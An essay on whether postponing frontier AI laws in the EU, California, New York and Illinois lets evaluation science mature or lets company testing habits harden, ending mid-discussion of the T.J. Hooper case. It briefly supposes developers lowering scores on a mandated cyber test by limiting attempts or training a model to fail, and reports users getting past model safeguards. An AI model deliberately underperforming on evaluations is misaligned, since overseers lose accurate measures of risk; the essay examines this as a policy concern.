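# Does delaying frontier AI rules buy time for better evaluation science, or entrench existing practice?

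## Which frontier AI rules have been delayed, and what they need measured

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the main duties in several of those laws take effect a year or more after passage. In 2025 and again in 2026, members of the US Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI models for several years. Supporters of delay often argue that the rules depend on tests of what a model can do, and that these tests are too immature for the law to rely on. Opponents answer that companies will meanwhile settle on their own ways of testing, which will then be hard to change or become the benchmark for the eventual law.

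Delay here means postponing rules. A pause in AI development, which would stop companies from training or releasing stronger models, is a separate proposal with its own literature. Companies can keep developing models while a rule is delayed, so a test that looked adequate when legislators set the rule's start date may be applied to much stronger models when the rule takes effect.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so legislators generally set a fixed threshold for the amount of computation used in training. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning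 and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. This kind of limit, called a compute threshold, identifies models that took a lot of computation to make but doesn't measure what they can do.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. Practice varies between developers, but the logic has five steps, and a made-up example shows where each can go wrong.

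The developer first chooses a harm and describes how it might come about. For example, someone with little training might use the model to break into a hospital's computer network. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists this as an early task for developers who sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. They write detailed scenarios for each severe risk they identify.

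The evaluators next create tasks that stand in for the harm. They can't test a model on a working hospital, so they build twenty practice networks, each with a security flaw and a file hidden behind it. The model passes a task if it retrieves the file. The test may overstate the danger because a real hospital may have staff who notice an intruder, and the practice networks have none. It may also understate the danger, since a real attacker may have weeks to work.

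The third step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's best performance. In a first run, the evaluators ask the model to break into each network once, and it succeeds on 4 of the 20. They then use a version that does not refuse such requests, give it a command line and standard hacking tools, and allow ten attempts at each network. With these changes it succeeds on 13, although the underlying model is nearly the same.

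The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of measured capability at which extra safeguards become necessary. If the threshold is half the tasks, the first run (20%) puts the model below it and the second (65%) puts it above. Signatories of the EU code must leave a safety margin for, among other things, weak elicitation. Here the developer would have needed a margin of 30 percentage points, and a team that had done only the first run would have had no obvious way of knowing that. Twenty tasks is also a small sample. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of one half will score anywhere from 6 to 14 in about 96% of tests.

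Last, the developer decides on safeguards. It might monitor accounts for signs of hacking, restrict who can use the model, guard the model's files more closely, or hold back the release. It then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends partly on how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get round them.

Evaluation science could improve the choice made at each step: which tasks represent the harm well, how much elicitation is enough, and where to set the threshold. People who call the tests immature are mostly referring to these choices.

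### What the laws ask developers to measure

Not every duty depends on such a test. The duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), for example, range from simple paperwork to the decision whether to release a model.

Whether the act applies can be decided by arithmetic. A frontier model is one above 10²⁶ operations, and the heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model giving its release date, languages and intended uses, and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty requires a capability test. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, which requires some evaluation, though a poor result would not in itself breach the duty.

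The tests matter more for the safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level. A large developer in Illinois will have to describe the capability thresholds it uses, the mitigations it applies, and how it reviews both before deploying a model. If it fails to follow its own framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The legislature did not set any capability thresholds or require any particular test.

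The EU code comes closer to making a test result decisive. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and go ahead with development or release only if they judge the risk acceptable.

The complaint that tests are immature therefore carries considerable weight against a rule under which a score decides whether a model may be released, but very little against a duty to report an accident. No test directly measures catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Even with a good score, inferring the chance of a disaster from a result such as 13 practice networks out of 20 is currently largely a matter of judgement.

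### Four forms of delay

Governments have put off rules in four ways, which differ in how much a developer must do in the meantime.

Illinois chose a phase-in, a schedule under which a law's duties begin on different later dates. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing statements about their ownership and contacts. The requirements for a safety framework and an annual independent audit begin on 1 January 2028. Because the dates are known in advance, developers can prepare, and Levi and colleagues suggest that they consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory.

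During an enforcement grace period, the duty already applies, but the regulator cannot yet penalise a breach or has said it will not. The EU's 2024 AI Act included such a period for general-purpose models. New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could begin requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls only from 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the year was meant to let developers work with the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

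A moratorium is a legal bar on making or enforcing rules for a set time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* traces American attempts to impose one. The first was a ten-year bar on state AI regulation, attached to the 2025 budget package. It would have covered state laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that promoted AI. Its backers cut it to five years as a compromise, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

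A rule with a conditional start date does not apply until some event occurs. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have set such a date for the AI Act's "high-risk" duties, which govern AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The duties would have started six or twelve months (depending on the kind of system) after the Commission decided that adequate support for compliance existed. That support could be technical standards or the Commission's own guidelines, so the Commission would have had some control over the timing. The proposal also set final dates on which the duties would begin even without that decision. Legislators dropped the condition, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the final dates the fixed start dates.

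Some forms of delay produce more evidence than others. A developer in a grace period already has a legal reason to test its models and keep records, even if it won't be fined for failing to. A moratorium on state laws removes that reason, unless federal law or the company's own interest provides another. A phase-in falls between the two, since a firm that expects an audit in 2028 has reason to build its records in 2027.

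### The dates

California was the first state to enact frontier AI rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, although some provisions take effect a year later, according to the National Law Review.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The delay came with substantive changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million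 instead of $30 million. Not all the changes favoured developers, since Cooley also lists additions on incident response and regulatory oversight. Any assessment of the New York delay will have to separate its effects from those of the new terms.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. The draft would put federal duties in place of the state ones, including published safety frameworks and an independent audit every six months. The ban on enforcement and the federal transparency and audit duties would all lapse after three years unless Congress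 renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

A separate bill, drawn from the draft, followed on 23 July. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill competes with many others. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September.

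| Rule | Form of delay | Dates | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Enforcement grace period | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | In force and enforceable, except for older models | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| EU high-risk duties, stand-alone uses (such as hiring and credit) | Phase-in, lengthened in 2026 | Moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | Not yet applicable | European Union |
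| EU high-risk duties, AI in regulated products (such as medical devices) | Phase-in, lengthened in 2026 | Moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Not yet applicable | European Union |
| California SB 53 | Short phase-in | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026; some provisions 1 January 2027 | In force | Cooley |
| New York RAISE Act | Later start date, set by amendment | Amended version signed 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force | Davis Polk |
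| Illinois SB 315 | Phase-in | In force 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed, not yet in force | Levi and colleagues |
| Ten-year bar on state AI laws | Moratorium | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 | Dropped | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Moratorium on state laws about model development | Three years from enactment | Draft of June 2026; related House bill introduced 23 July | Broadband Breakfast |

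### Why the EU's high-risk rules belong in the comparison

Two rows of the table cover the AI Act's high-risk duties, which depend on what AI is used for, not on whether the model is a frontier model. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices and toys among the regulated products. These duties can cover a small model that sorts job applications, but they don't cover even the largest model apart from its use.

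The EU's high-risk rules belong in the comparison because the EU delayed them partly to wait for technical tools. The recitals of the 2026 regulation cite the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the slow appointment of national authorities. Cooley treats the missing standards as the main reason for the longer of the two postponements, which gave stand-alone uses another 16 months. According to Morrison Foerster, New York instead gave developers extra time to assess and meet their obligations. Of the enacted delays in the table, the EU's high-risk postponement is the clearest case of legislators stating in the law that they were waiting for technical tools.

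These tools are harmonised standards, technical documents written at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records the standards' delays. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The regulation postponing the duties had come into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone duties were due to begin.

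The new dates also exempt more systems from the requirements. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer's hiring tool that first goes on sale in spring 2027 can now stay on the market unchanged without meeting the requirements, which it would have had to meet under the old timetable. The delay therefore entrenches existing practice through the transition clause, whatever happens to the standards.

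The EU postponed the duties for which it had requested harmonised standards, but not the duties for general-purpose models. Those began on schedule in August 2025, and the 2026 regulation did not delay them. Yet as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It pointed developers instead to the Code of Practice, which offers no presumption of compliance.

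## The case for waiting until the tests are better

The most careful advocates of waiting accept that future AI models could be dangerous. They expect a later law to be better because lawmakers will know more about which dangers are real and how to measure them. They also think there will be enough time to write it.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, argued for waiting in 2024, when he opposed a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the largest models submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball called the bill "simply premature". He argued that if evidence of danger emerged, legislators could write a new bill aimed at the most likely risks. He thought the federal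 government was better suited to the job than California, and that such evidence would probably prompt it to act too. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

### Ball's three conditions

The bill's supporters replied that once the evidence arrived, it would be too late. Ball thought this followed only if three things were all true:

- Models go from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, with little warning in between.
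- Nobody keeps those models under control. Their developers release them openly or supervise them badly, or rival companies release equally dangerous ones, or a hostile group builds its own.
- Governments stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the sudden leap the most believable. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the size and value of the target, not necessarily on the attacker's skill, so a modest gain in a model's ability could lead to a lot of harm. He thought loss of control was less likely, since companies such as OpenAI can watch for misuse and close accounts. He flatly rejected the idea that governments would be indifferent. During the pandemic, the US government had taken extraordinary control of the economy within weeks, and he thought the Defense Production Act would let it seize an AI company's computers if it had to.

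Disaster looks unlikely if it requires all three conditions. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be under 3%. But they probably aren't independent, because a sudden leap leaves developers less time to add safeguards and governments less time to react. If the leap had a 30% chance and each of the others then had a 60% chance, the chance of all three would be about 11%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how much the argument depends on treating the conditions as independent.

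The last condition is also stricter than the bill's supporters need. Even a government that reacts quickly may have lost something by waiting if it has only poor tools.

### What governments did after Mythos

Events in 2026 partly tested this reasoning. Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reported that the company at first refused to release it publicly because it could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities by early May.

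The Trump administration had come to office opposed to AI regulation, but it was now weighing an order that would require government review of new models before release, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, wanted developers to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". Other officials wanted the government to see models before release but have no power to block them.

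Trump rejected a draft order on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, and signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. It also tells agencies to set up classified tests of cyber capability, and says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

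Within weeks, the government was doing more than the order described. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after users reportedly got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline entirely for more than two weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations that federal officials had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

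Ball was right that the government would not be indifferent. It moved from hands-off policy to direct intervention in about two months, well inside his window of 6 to 18 months. Mythos may not be the only cause. A source told Axios that work on a related framework, for testing models before government bodies use them, had begun before Mythos came out (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

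Ball also predicted that waiting would produce a better law, but so far it has not. Members of Congress were still introducing competing bills in September. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. At that point, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe the result as licensing in practice, though the two think tanks are on opposite sides of American politics. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can suspend a company's main product "under criteria the public has never seen".

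This is partly because no federal statute was ready. As Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have set up a mandatory review without existing statutory authority, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can decline to take part in the voluntary review, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

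SB 1047 would not necessarily have handled Mythos better. Anthropic held the model back before the government ordered anything, so the most important safeguard in April was the company's own decision. This supports Ball's view that developers would control a dangerous model, at least in the first case, but it is a weaker reason to rely on the next company to do the same.

By then Ball's own position had moved. Before joining the White House, he wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor. They proposed placing duties on the companies that spend most on AI, for example those spending over $1 billion a year on research and development. They describe reducing uncertainty about the risks as arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now, and think some form of mandatory transparency is justified. They take no position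 on stricter duties.

In 2024, Ball treated the lack of evidence as a reason to hold off, but a year later as a reason to make companies disclose more. The two positions are partly compatible, because SB 1047 would also have exposed developers to damages, which a disclosure law need not do. But anyone who cites the 2024 essay against disclosure rules is citing a view Ball has since qualified.

### How much evidence a law needs

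A second argument for waiting is that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", as Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). The seventeen authors, mostly computer scientists, feared that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

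They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology such as search engines. Suppose 100 novices try to break into a practice network using only a search engine, and 20 succeed. Another 100 can also use the model, and 26 succeed. The marginal risk is the difference of 6 percentage points, but with groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly 770 people in each group.

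Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the studies are slow and expensive, and a newer model may be out before a study ends. A legislature that insists on this kind of proof may always be looking at results for an older model.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applies the standard much more widely. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". He points to past false alarms, such as the one over OpenAI's GPT-2, which many people called too dangerous to release. Far stronger models had since been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. His firm invests in AI companies, a conflict he has acknowledged. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that a venture capitalist should be a voice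 in the debate but "should not drive the conversation".

Casado's position leads to different laws from that of Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, though the two can sound alike. The co-authors ask for strong evidence before highly committal rules, but they also support more transparency, suggest a registry of capable models, and want a system for reporting harms after release. Casado wants evidence before any departure from existing rules. The Illinois duty to report accidents would probably meet the co-authors' standard but not Casado's.

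Neither version sets a standard for how much evidence would be enough. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call Bommasani and colleagues' milestones "unworkably vague". One milestone is a taxonomy of risks, and Casper and colleagues point to a published database of AI risks that arguably already meets it. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because AI companies produce or fund so much of it. If nobody says in advance what evidence would be enough, opponents of a rule can keep asking for more.

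Governments could get round this by agreeing on the response before the evidence arrives. An article in Transformer proposes that they commit now to restrictions that start only if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. Bommasani and colleagues want a similar blueprint that matches possible conditions to policy responses. This approach meets the demand for evidence, since no restriction starts without it, but it still depends on tests good enough to detect the capability.

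Mythos provided evidence about cyberattacks strong enough to change the mind of an administration that had opposed regulation. But that evidence came from a finished model, and at least one competitor had caught up within weeks, so evidence of this kind will probably arrive at about the same time as the danger.

Bommasani and colleagues later changed their emphasis. In July 2025, all seventeen authors published an article in *Science* with three new co-authors, who had worked with Bommasani on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), released six weeks earlier. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explained that policy can speed up the production of evidence, and so avoid "being paralyzed" by the lack of it. He suggested encouraging companies to let outsiders test models before release, publishing the results with details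 of the testers' time and access, and protecting good-faith testers from legal trouble. He also noted that people have used demands for evidence to block regulation.

In 2024, the group wanted research to determine who should disclose what, but by 2025 it wanted policymakers to help produce the evidence. Bommasani did not withdraw the demand for strong evidence before restrictive rules, so the argument for waiting still applies to laws that would stop a company from releasing a model. Its best-known academic supporters no longer back it for laws that would only require companies to test and report.

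### Compute thresholds as a stand-in

A law written before good tests exist has to use a stand-in for danger, usually a compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "no solid evidence" behind the thresholds then in use. Newsom likewise wrote in his veto message, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, that the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Models of this type improve when they use more computation on each answer, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. People who hear that a law covers the most dangerous models may wrongly assume that anything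 outside it is safe.

The threshold can also cover too many models. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that many more models than legislators intended will soon exceed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulators, who are short of technical staff, would then spend time on models well behind the frontier.

Even the count of training computation is open to dispute, and whether the law applies can depend on which stages it includes. Developers once used about 99% of training computation on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that later stages had grown to between 10% and 20% of the total by 2025. A model that used 0.85 × 10²⁶ operations in the first stage would total about 0.86 × 10²⁶ if later stages made up 1% of the total, but about 1.06 × 10²⁶ if they made up 20%, which would put it above the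 usual threshold of 10²⁶. California's SB 53 counts the later stages but leaves out computation used to produce answers.

These are good objections to relying on compute alone. They are less persuasive as reasons to have no law yet, because o1-mini would be just as unregulated without one. A partial law could still be worse than none if it gave false assurance, leading the public or Congress to treat the problem as solved. There is little sign that California's SB 53 had this effect, since New York and Illinois passed their own frontier laws after it.

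How much a bad proxy matters also depends on what the rule requires for the models it covers. Casper and colleagues agree that a rule preventing companies from deploying certain models would need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt. If a rule only requires developers to register a model, they consider the harm from a mistake "practically negligible", because a company would just do some unnecessary paperwork.

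Dickinson and Frazier give a reason to doubt that. An average environmental impact statement, the report that US agencies prepare before major projects, may cost $250,000 to $2 million, and AI paperwork could become as expensive. But Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a $2 million report would add at most about 1%. The same report could seriously burden a small company caught by an outdated compute threshold. A minimum size for covered companies, such as the revenue threshold in Illinois, largely solves that problem, even if legislators don't update the compute threshold.

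### Tests and auditors that are not ready

A law could avoid the proxy by naming a test, but companies would then have a reason to do well on that test whether or not their models became safer. Suppose the law restricted any model that broke into more than half of the twenty practice networks in the earlier example. A developer could lower the score by making only one attempt at each network, or by training the model to fail on networks of that kind. The model would still be just as able to attack real networks, and researchers would have lost a useful measurement.

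Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous property brought a model under the law, developers would have a "perverse" incentive to avoid looking for it. That is one reason they prefer a trigger based on spending, which doesn't depend on test results.

Neither worry applies much to the Illinois act, which names no test. Both apply to some extent to the EU code, because its signatories use their own risk tiers to justify a release. Waiting doesn't remove the incentive either. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents could be used in court. A company with no duty to test can avoid creating such documents by not testing for dangers.

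Concern about auditors' expertise is a more convincing reason for delay. Dickinson and Frazier argue that if a government requires audits without paying for the expertise to judge them, it gets "the appearance of oversight, not its reality". If few auditors can tell a thorough dangerous-capability evaluation from a weak one when the Illinois audits begin, a developer could pass with a weak one and cite the audit as proof of safety.

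Dickinson and Frazier propose a "sunrise clause", under which a law takes effect only when conditions such as standard measurements or independent testing capacity exist. This is a sensible safeguard if someone has the money and motive to build that capacity. Otherwise it may delay that work, since companies that would rather avoid audits have no reason to help train auditors. A fixed date gives audit firms a market to prepare for, and Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty. However, the auditors may still not be good enough when the date arrives.

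Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will write sunrise clauses, since doing so well takes patience that doesn't help win elections. They would rather rely on the courts, which can apply existing rules on negligence and defective products to AI and bring out facts about failures in the process. That may work well when a chatbot defames someone, but it is much less suited to an attack that kills dozens of people, because a lawsuit would come only afterwards. They accept that truly novel, systemic risks may need targeted and temporary statutes, but a legislature would have trouble recognising such a risk in time if it had also put off the rules that require companies to test and report.

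## The case that delay lets existing practice harden

Critics of delay argue that when lawmakers put off a rule, it later has to displace habits that formed in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made the classic version of this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### Collingridge's dilemma

To stop a technology from doing harm, people must know what harm it will do while they can still change it. Collingridge thought they rarely do. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify the change. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes Collingridge on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, its design and use would have been easy to change, but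 nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Once those harms were obvious, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Each side of the debate over AI rules can cite half of Collingridge's dilemma. Ball stressed in a 2024 essay how little legislators knew, while critics of delay stress how difficult control becomes. Collingridge himself advised preferring correctable decisions, whose mistakes show up quickly, do little damage and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), find that people who cite the dilemma often neglect the rest of his work, including his advice to keep several technical options open and expose experts to more criticism. For AI rules, Collingridge's advice seems to favour a law that legislators can easily amend over either a long moratorium or a detailed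 permanent code.

But being able to correct mistakes costs money, and Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend without estimating how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, a kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. In 1908, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy thinks the effects of most technologies are partly predictable. For example, people could forecast the effects of the electric car when it was new in 1990 far better than they could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. The effects of frontier AI are probably partly predictable too, at least for cyberattacks, where Mythos gave governments a fairly clear warning.

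Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over powerful companies. They also see a tension between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which need large, urgent ones. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would create the same tension, because a law designed for gradual correction might change too slowly.

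The historical record is more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson observes that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. Supporters of controls often lost at first, but found it easier to win as pollution grew and engineers showed that controls were affordable. Parson counts this as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden or irreversible damage. Control has been slower where scientists had only just discovered how the harm occurred, as with damage to the ozone layer. Parson also expects trouble with loosely defined technologies, including AI.

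So entrenchment usually delays control and makes it more expensive, but not impossible. How much the delay matters depends on the harm done in the meantime. A country can recover more easily from a few more years of smog than from an engineered pandemic.

### Why changing course costs more each year

Practice can harden without anyone intending it. Economists call it increasing returns when something becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a choice between two technologies that both improve with use. Chance events could lock the economy into one of them, even if it wasn't the better one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies might not be enough to get it out.

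*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version, models two kinds of adopter with opposite preferences, who arrive in random order. The same arithmetic works for AI testing. Suppose half of developers prefer quick automated tests, and the other half value slower trials with human experts 3 points more. Each method also gains 1 point for every developer already using it, because more tools and trained staff become available.

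Once the automated tests are more than 3 users ahead, every developer chooses automation, even those who would rather run trials, and the lead keeps growing. To get the next developer who prefers trials to run them, a government would have to offer more than 1 point when the lead is 4 users, but more than 7 points when it is 10. A government that knows which method is better can therefore offer a smaller incentive if it acts early.

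*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur, and all four have counterparts in AI testing. A developer that has built a testing platform wants to spread the cost over many models. Its staff get better at the tests they already run. Customers want results they can compare with those of other companies. Developers also try to pick the method they expect to become standard, which helps make it standard. Pierson thinks increasing returns are especially strong in politics, because politicians tend to think short-term and political institutions usually favour the status quo.

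The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this kind of lock-in is common. They argue that if a better option is worth the cost of switching, an investor can make money by backing it. They add that it makes little sense to call a result inefficient if people chose as well as they could with what they knew. Pierson replies that investors can't capture the gains when most of the benefit goes to other people. That seems right for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a better test of whether a model helps terrorists is worth far more to the public than to the company that pays for it.

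A bigger doubt is whether AI testing is hardening at all. Test tasks quickly become too easy. Once a model can break into all twenty practice networks, the developer needs harder ones, however much it spent on the old set. Arrangements such as who runs the tests, how much time testers get, what the company publishes, and who can stop a release will probably last longer. A company that has always tested in-house will have planned its releases around that, and a law that later gives outside testers six weeks with each model would disrupt its schedule. Increasing returns are therefore a better argument against delaying rules on access and disclosure than against waiting to specify the tests.

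### How a company's routine becomes compliance

Practice can also harden because courts and regulators accept it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity: the organisations that a law is supposed to govern help to determine what the law means. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999) illustrates it with the grievance procedures that American employers set up under equal employment law. The process has three steps:

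- Faced with a vague law, professionals promote a particular way of complying, here an internal procedure for complaints.
- Employers adopt it, partly to save money and partly to show that they take the law seriously.
- Courts come to treat the procedure as part of what fair treatment means, so having one brings a legal advantage.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly deferred to structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and eventually inferred from their mere presence that an employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs lacked clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on features of the organisation that nobody could observe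 directly.

The second condition fits frontier AI well. A judge can't see whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether the testers tried hard enough to find out. A published safety framework with capability thresholds and named committees is much easier to see. A court could easily take a well-written framework as evidence that the company was careful, even if the tests behind it were weak.

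The court opinions are limited evidence, because some employers with good procedures may have discriminated less, which would justify some of the deference. Edelman and colleagues worry most about cases in which judges accepted the structures despite evidence of discriminatory acts.

More importantly, the discrimination law was already in force. Employers were responding to an early, vague rule, as websites later did with cookie-consent banners under EU privacy law. An early AI law could also leave companies to decide what compliance looks like. The Illinois act sets no capability thresholds, so companies and their advisers will have to work out what a respectable framework is. Waiting could even reduce the problem if it allowed legislators to write more specific duties.

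Critics of delay can use Edelman's work only if they show that company routines gain more authority when there is no law at all. That is plausible, because legislators who eventually write a law need a starting point and may copy company frameworks. But a vague law would leave the details to companies whether it passed in 2025 or 2028. Someone with the skill and authority to check whether the routines work would protect either law, and an early law at least gives that person something to enforce.

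### Custom as a legal benchmark

Even without an AI statute, a person harmed by a model can sue for negligence. The court then asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and may look at what other developers do. A company that tested its model in the usual way has a good argument that it was careful. The longer legislators wait, the more established the testing practices that companies created for themselves become.

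American courts have long limited this defence. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug operators didn't supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts have the final say on what precautions the law requires.

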